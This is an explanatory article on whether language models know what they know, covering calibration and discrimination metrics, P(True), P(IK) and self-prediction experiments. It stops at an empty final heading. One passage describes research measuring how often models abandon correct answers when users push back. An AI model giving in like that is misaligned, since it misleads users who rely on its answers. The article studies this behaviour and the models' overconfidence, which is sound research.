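# Whether language models know what they know and can predict their own behaviour

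## What it means for a model to know itself, and how this is scored

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer requests. People can ask these models about themselves, and research has concentrated on whether a model knows the answer to a given question and what it would output on a given prompt, because anyone who can run the model can check the answers. Self-knowledge here means the ability to report correctly on one's own knowledge or behaviour, wherever the reports come from. The term does not imply that a model is conscious.

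In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether models built at Anthropic, the AI company where they worked, know which questions they can answer. They trained a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to estimate the probability that it would answer a question correctly. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" (Idaho's), it estimated 18%. To check such estimates, they drew 30 answers per question from the model and took the share of correct ones as the true probability, so 18% is about right if five or six of the 30 answers name Idaho.

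*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour. In one example, the experimenters ask the model whether its output would be even or odd if it were prompted for the next number after 1, 4, 6. Then, in a separate conversation, they give it that prompt alone and check its output. In the paper's illustration the model continues with 2, so "even" is the correct prediction. The prediction is scored against the model's own output, so it is correct even if 2 is not a sensible continuation of the sequence.

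Binder and colleagues regard asking a model whether it knows something as a form of asking what it would do, where the property to predict is whether its answer is correct. But correctness depends partly on the world, to which the model has no direct access, unlike properties that depend only on the output, such as whether it is an even number. A model could therefore predict its own answer perfectly and still misjudge whether that answer is right.

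In these examples nobody needs the model's report, because running the model is easy, but a report could be useful where checking is hard. Kadavath and colleagues treat the ability to recognise what one does and doesn't know as a prerequisite for an honest AI system. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that tests of behaviour cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may encounter, so developers may want to ask the model what it would do in the others. Experiments on checkable questions give some idea of how reliable its answers would be.

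### How a model produces its answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the probability of a whole output $y$ on a prompt $x$ as the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell} P(y_\ell \mid x, y_{<\ell})$$

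Here $y_{<\ell}$ stands for the tokens already written. To produce text, the software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and the temperature $T$ sets how random it is. If the model's raw score for token $i$ is $z_i$, the token's probability is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures make them more even, and as the temperature goes to 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Thirty samples at temperature 1 may therefore contain many different answers to the rodeo question, while at temperature 0 the model in principle always gives the same answer, and a prediction can be checked against it.

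A pretrained model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people prefer. The distinction matters for self-knowledge because a pretrained model's probabilities reflect how often things follow one another in text, and reinforcement learning shifts them towards outputs that earned reward. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with pretrained models rather than the post-trained assistants that people use today.

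Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In several experiments, researchers fine-tune a model on records of its own behaviour. This training can change the behaviour the model is learning to report, so Binder and colleagues scored predictions against what the model did after fine-tuning.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Binder and colleagues did not allow this during self-prediction. If they had, a model could have written down the next number in the sequence and then checked whether it was even. It would have been answering the original prompt instead of predicting its answer.

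### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions and gives a confidence $p_i$ for each answer. The model may write this confidence out, or the experimenter may read it from token probabilities, such as the probability of "True" when the model judges its own proposed answer. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The model is calibrated if its confidence matches the frequency of success: of the answers with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and compares, in each group $k$, the average confidence $\bar p_k$ with the share of right answers $a_k$:

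$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k - \bar p_k \rvert$$

where $n_k$ is the number of answers in the group. Zero is perfect. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size, which makes the sum a plain average of ten gaps.

The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

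Lower is better, and a model that gives 50% every time scores 0.25.

Neither number isolates the thing a user often most wants from a confidence, namely that it tells right answers from wrong ones. This is discrimination, and the standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong ones a user would accept at each confidence threshold. The area has a simpler reading. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the version that counts ties as one half:

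$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(C^+ = C^-)$$

where $C^+$ is the confidence of the right answer and $C^-$ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

An example with ten questions shows how the measures differ. Two models each get six questions right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to five answers, all of which are right, and 30% to the other five, one of which is right.

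| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 60% on all ten | 90% on five, 30% on five |
| Right answers | 6 of 10 | 5 of 5, then 1 of 5 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | about 0.92 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every answer 60% confidence and 60% of its answers are right. Its Brier score is $(6 \times 0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.6^2)/10 = 0.24$, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Model B's confidence differs from its accuracy by 10 points in both groups (90% confidence with 100% accuracy, and 30% with 20%), so its calibration error is 0.1. Its Brier score is $(5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.7^2 + 4 \times 0.3^2)/10 = 0.09$. Its AUROC is computed from the $6 \times 4 = 24$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 20 pairs and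 ties in the other four. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is $22/24$, or about 0.92.

So B is slightly worse calibrated than A but far more informative. A user who accepts only B's 90% answers gets five right out of five. Reading B's 90% as 100% and its 30% as 20% also removes its calibration error without changing its AUROC. A gives every answer the same confidence, so a user can't use it to pick out the answers more likely to be right, and relabelling wouldn't change that.

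The Brier score registers both properties, and one can see how by splitting it up. When all answers in a group share one confidence, and $a$ is the overall share of right answers,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar p_k - a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

The last term is 0.24 for both models, since both get 60% right. The other two terms are zero for Model A. For Model B, poor calibration adds 0.01 to the score, and sorting its answers into a more accurate group and a less accurate one subtracts 0.16.

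Real models can also do well on ranking and badly on calibration. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a test on medical questions, reports an AUROC of 0.811 and a calibration error of 0.331 for the model Microsoft-Decision-1. The model ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but its confidence was far too high.

All of these measures have weaknesses. The AUROC needs enough right and wrong answers, and the rheumatology study reports it only where a model has at least five of each. On one of its question sets, two GPT-6 models made too few errors. The measures also assume that every answer is either right or wrong. When answers earn a graded score, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and Huang and colleagues found that this choice could reverse the ranking of confidence measures. For GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions, a measure based on the output's probability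 looked worse than its rivals with a cut-off below 0.2 and best with one above 0.8. A right answer also doesn't always reflect knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100, where picking numbers at random succeeds about three times in four.

### Scoring a prediction of behaviour

Self-prediction is a model's statement of what it would output or do on a prompt. It is scored against object-level behaviour, meaning what the model outputs when it gets the prompt itself. Binder and colleagues record that output at temperature 0, extract a property from it (such as its second character, or whether the chosen option is the wealth-seeking one) and count the prediction as correct if it matches that property. They ask for a property because the model could produce the whole output just by ignoring the words "suppose you were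 asked" and answering the prompt that follows. They ask for the prediction in a separate conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier answer.

The share of correct predictions means little unless we know how predictable the behaviour is. If a model's continuations of number sequences are even 80% of the time, a guesser who always answers "even" is right 80% of the time. This is the most-common-answer baseline, and Binder and colleagues count any result that doesn't beat it as a failure. A self-prediction accuracy of 75% would be worse than always guessing "even". The baseline is much lower for the second character of an output, because there are many possible values, so accuracies on different properties can't be compared without their baselines. Like Model A above, the constant guesser has the overall frequency right but can't tell one case from another.

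For a model at temperature 1, a prediction can target the distribution of outputs rather than a single output. If the model, asked to name an animal, outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfectly calibrated prediction gives "a" a 70% probability of being the second character.

For behaviour such as giving in to a user who objects, the natural thing to predict is how often it happens. Blandfort and Pawar measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback in each subject of a multiple-choice test, and ask the model to predict the rate for each subject. Their main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero. They also report the average absolute error. The correlation roughly measures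 discrimination, and the error roughly measures calibration. For example, a model that overstated every rate by 20 percentage points would have a perfect correlation and an error of 0.2.

### Where a correct report can come from

A model that beats the baseline has given correct reports, but the score is silent on how. There are three candidates.

The question may be easy or hard for every model. Almost any model of 2022 would have been right to have low confidence about a rodeo hall of fame, and Kadavath and colleagues concede that their training may have taught the model "how hard is this question in general?" Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared three models of similar size and found that a pair was either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Using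 one model's success or failure on a factual question to predict another's would therefore be correct about 80% of the time.

The model may instead have learned general facts about AI assistants. Training text contains a lot about how chatbots behave, including that they give in to users, and a model can apply this to itself as it would to any other assistant. Blandfort and Pawar check for this with a generic-subject control, in which they ask the same question with the same information, but about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If the generic answers predict the model's behaviour just as well, asking the model about itself has added nothing.

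The remaining candidate is privileged access, which *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) defines as information about a model's internal state that is available to the model but not to an outside observer. Such access is at least conceivable, because the same network makes the prediction and produces the behaviour. In Binder and colleagues' test, a model must correctly report a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. "I am GPT-4o" fails, since that fact is probably in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might pass or fail, because if training included many corrections of the model's arithmetic, an outsider could draw the same conclusion from them.

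Nobody can hand over a model's entire training data, so experiments approximate the test. One takes a model M1 and a second model M2, fine-tunes both on the same records of M1's behaviour, and has both predict M1 on new prompts. M2 can judge how hard a question is, it knows about AI assistants, and it has seen the same evidence about M1. What it lacks is M1's internal state. If M1 still predicts M1 better, that is evidence of privileged access. (Binder and colleagues found such a lead on short outputs; Karvonen and colleagues, on a different task, found none.)

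A single comparison can mislead, because one model may just be better at predicting. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama3-70B did. The remedy is to run the comparison in both directions. Write $a_{ij}$ for the accuracy of model $i$ at predicting model $j$, and suppose that it is the sum of the predictor's skill $s_i$, the target's predictability $d_j$ and, only where predictor and target are the same model, a bonus $b$. Then

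$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{11} + a_{22} - a_{12} - a_{21})$$

Skill and predictability cancel out, leaving the bonus. Real accuracies don't necessarily add up so neatly, but this is why researchers train pairs of models on each other.

Shared difficulty can still hide a real advantage in self-prediction. If M1 and M2 mostly succeed on the same questions, M2's estimate of its own chances is a good substitute for M1's estimate of its own. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also score predictors on only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, where a model that predicts the other's success from its own is always wrong. A missing advantage can also mean that there was little to find, because models that all behave alike have no distinctive behaviour to predict.

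A model can also win this comparison without using any information about itself as such. Suppose M1 tends to complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". If asked what some unnamed model would write, M1 might well guess "Fuji", which would be right about M1. A very different M2 would guess another mountain and lose the comparison. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song and Mahowald, 2025) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which a model's reports must predict its own probabilities better than the reports of another model with nearly identical internal knowledge would.

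## Asking a model whether its own answer is true

In July 2022 Kadavath and colleagues described a way to measure a language model's confidence in its own answer. The model answers a question. The experimenters then show it the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is true, and record the probability it gives to "True", which they call P(True). Later researchers used the method widely, and *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) calls it the most prominent self-evaluation baseline.

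Kadavath and colleagues started with ordinary multiple-choice questions before moving on to P(True). They used four pretrained models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks from many researchers; MMLU, exam-style questions in 57 subjects; TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions; and LogiQA and QuALITY, two tests of logic and reading. The open-ended tasks were arithmetic, trivia questions (TriviaQA), filling in a missing word in a passage (Lambada), mathematical word problems (GSM8k) and writing short Python functions (HumanEval).

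### Choosing from a list

The multiple-choice format, in short form, looks like this:

```
Question: Who was the first US president?
Choices:
(A) Barack Obama
(B) George Washington
(C) Michael Jackson
Answer:
```

The model only has to continue with a letter, and the experimenters measure the probability it gives each letter. In this format the largest model was well calibrated across BIG Bench. Calibration improved with model size, and also when the prompt began with five solved examples (five-shot) instead of none (zero-shot). Large models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, which is hard for them, and on TruthfulQA. Across BIG Bench tasks, calibration had no noticeable correlation with accuracy, so a model could do badly on a task and still give its answers suitably low probabilities.

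There is a reason to expect this from a program that predicts text. Pretraining uses the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ when the token that actually comes next had probability $p$. Suppose that, among cases that look alike to the model, a certain letter comes next in a share $q$ of them. If the model gives that letter probability $p$ and the alternatives the rest, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

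The slope of this function is zero when $q/p = (1-q)/(1-p)$, which gives $p = q$, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the frequency. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this connection to develop a theory, which predicts that pretrained models are calibrated on questions that resemble their training data.

The options have to be visible because otherwise the probability spreads over different wordings of the same answer. A model that is certain the answer is George Washington might write "Washington", "George Washington" or a longer description, so no single wording has a probability near 100%. Lettered options avoid this because each answer corresponds to one token. Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration with BIG Bench's default format, which also lists the options but requires the model to write out its choice in full.

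### None of the above

A model choosing from a list only has to compare the options. It can prefer Washington to Obama and Michael Jackson without being sure about Washington, as long as the other two look worse. To test whether a model can judge each option by itself, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of every question with "none of the above". Where the last option had been the right answer, the model now had to reject all the other options.

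Accuracy and calibration on MMLU both fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and neither five nor twenty solved examples fixed this. Including that option makes some questions ambiguous, though Kadavath and colleagues judged that it suits the vast majority of MMLU questions.

Later models had the same weakness. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU and let them write out their reasoning first. Scores stayed close to normal when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, but dropped by 30–50% when it replaced the right answer, two cases that the 2022 experiment had mixed. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Some of the drop may come from flawed questions. For example, once "a fetus" is no longer an option in a question about stages of development,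 "an embryo" becomes a defensible answer. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out such questions, but it agreed with human annotators on only 72.4% of a sample.

The drop was much smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer before looking at the options and choose "none of the above" if its result isn't listed. In subjects where it has to compare the options, the most plausible one still looks best even when all of them are wrong. This fits the suspicion that good multiple-choice probabilities come largely from comparing the options.

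Tam and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on questions that included "none of the above" as an option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong. So some of the improvement came from choosing that option more often.

### One answer at a time

Kadavath and colleagues next dropped the list and asked about a single answer:

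```
Question: Who was the first US president?
Proposed Answer: Washington
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

Each multiple-choice question was turned into two True/False problems, one proposing the right answer and the other a wrong answer chosen at random. The largest model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 100%. Accuracy also rose with model size, so the larger models' probabilities did separate true answers from false ones. Calibration alone would not have shown this, because half of the proposed answers were true and a model that always gave 50% would also have been calibrated.

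An open-ended question has no answer options, so the model supplies the proposed answer itself. The experimenters sampled an answer at temperature 1, inserted it as the proposed answer and read the probability of "(A)", which is the basic form of P(True). On nearly every task, P(True) separated right from wrong answers better as the models grew. Answers to which the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its average answer.

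The probabilities were poorly calibrated in the zero-shot test. Most were near 50%, and on arithmetic nearly all were above 50% for both right and wrong answers. The test was only loosely zero-shot, since the prompt contained six handwritten worked examples, the same for every task. It was the first prompt that Kadavath and colleagues tried. With 20 solved examples from the task being tested, calibration became reasonably good. The added examples improved the AUROC much less, which measures how often a right answer gets a higher probability than a wrong one.

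These solved examples came at random from the test sets. The model can learn a lot about the task from them, probably including how often a proposed answer is right, though they don't reveal the answer to the question being tested. Suppose the model gets only 20% of a task's questions right, but its P(True) values all lie near 50%. It is far too confident, and a prompt in which 16 of 20 proposed answers are false gives it reason to lower all those values. Doing so improves calibration without changing the ranking, which is roughly what Kadavath and colleagues observed. Someone with a new kind of question has no such examples and should expect something closer to the zero-shot result.

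Kadavath and colleagues also compared the accuracy of all answers with the accuracy of those whose P(True) was above 50%. The gap grew with model size, and they took this as a sign that larger models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. But the gap also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose 70% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones get a P(True) above 50%. If 5% of all its answers are right, keeping only those with a P(True) above 50% raises accuracy by 6 percentage points, to 11%. If half are right, equally good judgement raises accuracy by 20 points, to 70%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers in this way, and it also rose with the size of the judging model. The evidence that larger models are better at judging answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve faster at judging than at answering.

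### Showing the model several of its answers

P(True) improved further when the model could see other answers it had given. The experimenters sampled five, listed them and asked about one:

```
Question: Who was the third US president?
Here are some brainstormed ideas: Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson, Washington
Possible Answer: Monroe
Is the possible answer:
(A) True
(B) False
```

The list helped significantly on short answers, but less on code and written solutions to math problems. On every task, combining the five samples with 20 solved examples gave the best Brier scores.

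Kadavath and colleagues note that this resembles self-consistency, a method that samples many answers and keeps the most frequent. In the six worked examples in their fixed prompt, the proposed answer appears three times among the five ideas when it is true and once when it is false. For 33 × 849, the five ideas are five different wrong numbers. A model could therefore do well by giving a high P(True) to answers that recur. That would also explain why the list helped less with code and long solutions, since two samples of those are rarely identical.

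If the model is counting, we learn little about privileged access from the improvement. The list shows which answers the model tends to give, but anyone who reads it can see that too.

### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

The wrong options in the earlier True/False test came at random from a list, so they could include names as easy to reject as Michael Jackson. A model's own wrong answers are harder to reject, because it gave them enough probability to write them. Suppose a model gives Thomas Jefferson a 45% probability of being the third president and James Monroe 40%. If it writes "Monroe", it then has to reject an answer that it rates almost as likely as the right one. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that many samples lie this close to the model's own boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model may be overconfident about its own samples.

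They also had models of each size judge answers from models of every size. Answers from smaller models were easier for all of them to judge. This suggests that the difficulty depends on how plausible the mistakes are rather than on which model made them, because a large model's plausible mistakes are hard for other models to spot too. A pretrained model usually can't tell whose answer it is judging, since nothing in the prompt marks which tokens it wrote.

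An assistant's chat format labels every message as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these labels to separate the effect of authorship from that of question difficulty. They presented each of the four options in MMLU questions once as the assistant's answer and once as part of the user's message, and measured P(True) both times. Across six open-weight assistants, P(True) was on average about 16 percentage points higher when the same answer was labelled as the assistant's, and the calibration error was 0.098 higher. For GPT-5.2, the difference in P(True) was about 8 percentage points.

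Some of this effect is arguably reasonable, because if an assistant usually gets a question right, its giving an answer is evidence for that answer. In this experiment the evidence was false, because the experimenters had planted the answers and three of the four were wrong. But the effect also appeared on GSM8k's mathematical problems, which have no options to plant. There the assistant's label raised P(True) by about 20 points on average and made calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it. The "proposed answer" wording of 2022 already comes close to this.

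### What RLHF does to the probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless assistants, which looked very badly calibrated. This is expected, because reinforcement learning favours rewarded outputs and, unlike the cross-entropy loss, does not push the model's probabilities to match how often its answers are right. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on all three evaluations they tried.

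For a choice between two options, a temperature $T$ changes a probability $p$ into $p'$ as follows:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $T = 2.5$, a probability of 99% becomes 86%, 95% becomes 76%, and 50% doesn't change. Probabilities move towards 50% but keep their order, so a higher temperature can't help a model whose probabilities no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Raising the temperature worked here because RLHF had mostly pushed the probabilities towards 0% and 100% and left useful information in their order.

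It is uncertain how far this carries over to other assistants. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule it out. In all six pairs of models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared, the assistant was worse calibrated on MMLU than the pretrained model it came from.

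Tests of P(True) on post-trained models show the same loss of calibration, but discrimination varies widely. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured P(True) for ten open-weight models on questions in six languages. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared P(True) with a signal that takes less compute, the average probability the model had given to the tokens of its answer.

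| Source | Models | Questions | AUROC of P(True) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeom and colleagues | ten models, mean | TriviaQA | 0.82 |
| Yeom and colleagues | ten models, mean | MMLU in translation | 0.69 |
| Phalod | Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 0.89 |
| Phalod | Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.67 |
| Phalod | TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.36 |
| *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* | three models | questions about tables | 0.51–0.61 |

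The calibration error in Yeom and colleagues' tests was very high, between 0.27 and 0.37. They also kept the answers fixed and changed only the language of the instruction to judge them. On average this changed the AUROC by at most 0.02, but P(True) for individual answers could change drastically. One correct French answer had a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

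On science questions, Phalod found that P(True) did much better for Qwen2.5-7B than the probability of an option's full text, which takes less compute but had an AUROC of only 0.555. That signal is easy to beat, because Kadavath and colleagues had found poorer calibration in this kind of format. On TruthfulQA, summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of averaging them often gave a better signal than P(True). The wording of the request also mattered. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, asking the model to audit an answer instead of asking whether it was correct raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

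TinyLlama's value of 0.36 is below chance, so its wrong answers tended to get a higher P(True) than its right ones. Phalod suggests that errors on TruthfulQA may reflect misconceptions rather than slips, and a model that has absorbed a misconception will probably endorse it again when asked to check. That can't be the whole explanation, because P(True) also did badly on questions about tables, where one would expect slips. For the Gemini model in that test, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.507, while the confidence the model stated in words or numbers had an AUROC of 0.812. The model evidently had some information about which of its answers were right that P(True) did not capture.

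### From calibration to self-knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues argue that if a model can say with good calibration whether it knows an answer, it must have some knowledge of its own knowledge. But P(True), as they say, concerns whether people in general would accept a particular answer as correct, which is a question about the world and not about what the model knows. For example, whether Monroe was the third president doesn't depend on the model having written that he was.

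In the cross-evaluation, larger models were better judges of every model's answers, so a bigger model could judge a small model's answer better than the small model could. The comparison of Qwen and Llama in *Generalized Correctness Models* gave the same result. These findings suggest that P(True) does not draw mainly on information private to the model, which should have given each model an advantage in judging its own answers.

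Calibration alone doesn't show that a model knows the subject. On hard tasks like GSM8k, the smaller models of 2022 got nearly everything wrong, so they could be well calibrated just by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked pretrained models about all four options of each MMLU question, so a quarter of the answers were true. Gemma 3 4B had a calibration error of only 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.188. But a model that gave every answer a P(True) of 25% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. So Gemma was well calibrated but had almost no ability to tell true answers from false ones. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B had a similar calibration error, 0.03, but a Brier score of 0.099, so its P(True) did carry information about which answers were true.

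Good discrimination also doesn't prove that a model is evaluating its answer, since a judge who knew only which questions were easy would have an AUROC above 0.5 without examining any answer.

There is still an argument for a closer link between calibration and self-knowledge. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* defines a model's confidence in an answer as the share of its sampled answers that have the same meaning. The theory predicts that this confidence will be calibrated if the model "knows", before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed. One can test this condition by training a small addition to the model to predict, from the question alone, which answer the model will give. If the theory is right, this kind of calibration goes together with information about what the model will say, whereas P(True) measures how the model judges an existing answer.

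Testing a model's own knowledge requires removing the proposed answer and asking how likely the model is to get the question right. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate this probability, called P(IK) for "I know".

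## Training a model to predict which questions it can answer

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues first had to find out which questions a model could answer. They sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 to each question in TriviaQA's training set, and a program compared every answer with the reference answer. Each prompt included ten solved trivia questions so that the model would answer in a format the program could check. They then trained the model to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone.

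The researchers considered two ways for the model to give its prediction. One was to ask "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and train the model to reply with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. The other was to add an output head for the prediction. They had hoped solved examples would help the first version on unfamiliar tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they used the output head.

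### The output head and its targets

As a model reads a question, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, and the list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. An output head turns a hidden state into a prediction. The model's existing head gives a probability for every possible next token, while the new one gives a single probability. If $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the question, a simple head of this kind computes

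$$P(\mathrm{IK}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the head, so the hidden states also changed.

Suppose 20 of the 30 answers to a question are right and 10 are wrong. The training set then contains 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". If the model predicts $p$, the cross-entropy loss over the 30 copies is

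$$L(p) = -20\log p - 10\log(1-p)$$

A prediction of 90% gives a loss of 25.1, and 50% gives 20.8. The loss is lowest, at 19.1, when $p = 2/3$, the share of right answers. Training on the 30 yes-or-no labels therefore has the same effect as training on a single target of 67%.

These targets are rough. With 30 samples and a true success rate of two thirds, the measured success rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues found they needed unusually large training batches to learn from such noisy labels. Each batch held 7,680 copies, equivalent to 30 copies each of 256 questions.

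A high target also doesn't always mean the model knows something. In Owain Evans's example of the composite integer, 74 of the 100 possible answers are right, so a model that picks at random will get about 22 out of 30 right. Its target is higher than in the 20-to-10 case, although it may have no idea what a composite number is. A prediction of 74% would accurately forecast the model's success but would be wrong as a measure of its knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes the same problem with two-option questions. Guessing succeeds half the time on these, so a predictor can gain accuracy just by recognising the type of question.

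A method that needs no training is to measure how much a model's answers vary, on the theory that a model able to answer a question will keep giving the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by sampling 200 answers per question and estimating their entropy, a measure of spread. On trivia, entropy was lower for questions the model got right. But on the HumanEval programming tasks, the method became less accurate as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

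### From trivia to other tasks

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. To see how far the training carried over to other kinds of questions, Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on trivia only, and another on trivia, arithmetic, missing words (LAMBADA) and Python functions. They trained neither version on GSM8K's math word problems. For the scores below, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers are right.

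| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

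When the head was trained only on trivia, its discrimination transferred to arithmetic but its calibration did not. The AUROC was higher on arithmetic than on trivia, but the Brier score was worse. This can happen because the AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose the head learns the right order, but on a new task the number inside $\sigma$ is always too low by 2. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time then gets a P(IK) of 55%, and one that it answers correctly 30% of the time gets 5%. The order is the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, but both predictions are far too low, as P(IK) mostly was on unfamiliar tasks. The head can learn from trivia which signs go with success, but not how often the model succeeds at other tasks.

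Predictions were worse on LAMBADA because nearly all of its questions got a low P(IK). The Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. P(IK) also ranked the questions poorly, so adding a constant to every score would not have fixed the predictions. Training on LAMBADA questions fixed both the low scores and the ranking.

The high AUROC on arithmetic is less impressive than it looks, because the problems range from "What is 4 plus 9?" to multiplying three-digit numbers, and the rule that longer numbers are harder would correctly rank many of them by difficulty for any model. On GSM8K, the broader training improved calibration, although P(IK) went from mostly too low to too high. The Brier scores there also make the predictions look better than they are, because the model fails most of these problems and a low P(IK) is nearly always right.

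Newer models show the same pattern. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, a version of Qwen3-8B learned from exam questions (MMLU) to predict whether other models' answers were right. Unlike P(IK), it could see the answers. On TriviaQA, its AUROC of 0.896 was as good as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for that predictor. Adjusting its confidence levels using 5% of the TriviaQA records reduced the error to 0.031. A small number of examples from a new task can therefore restore calibration when only calibration has failed.

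### Adding an article or a hint

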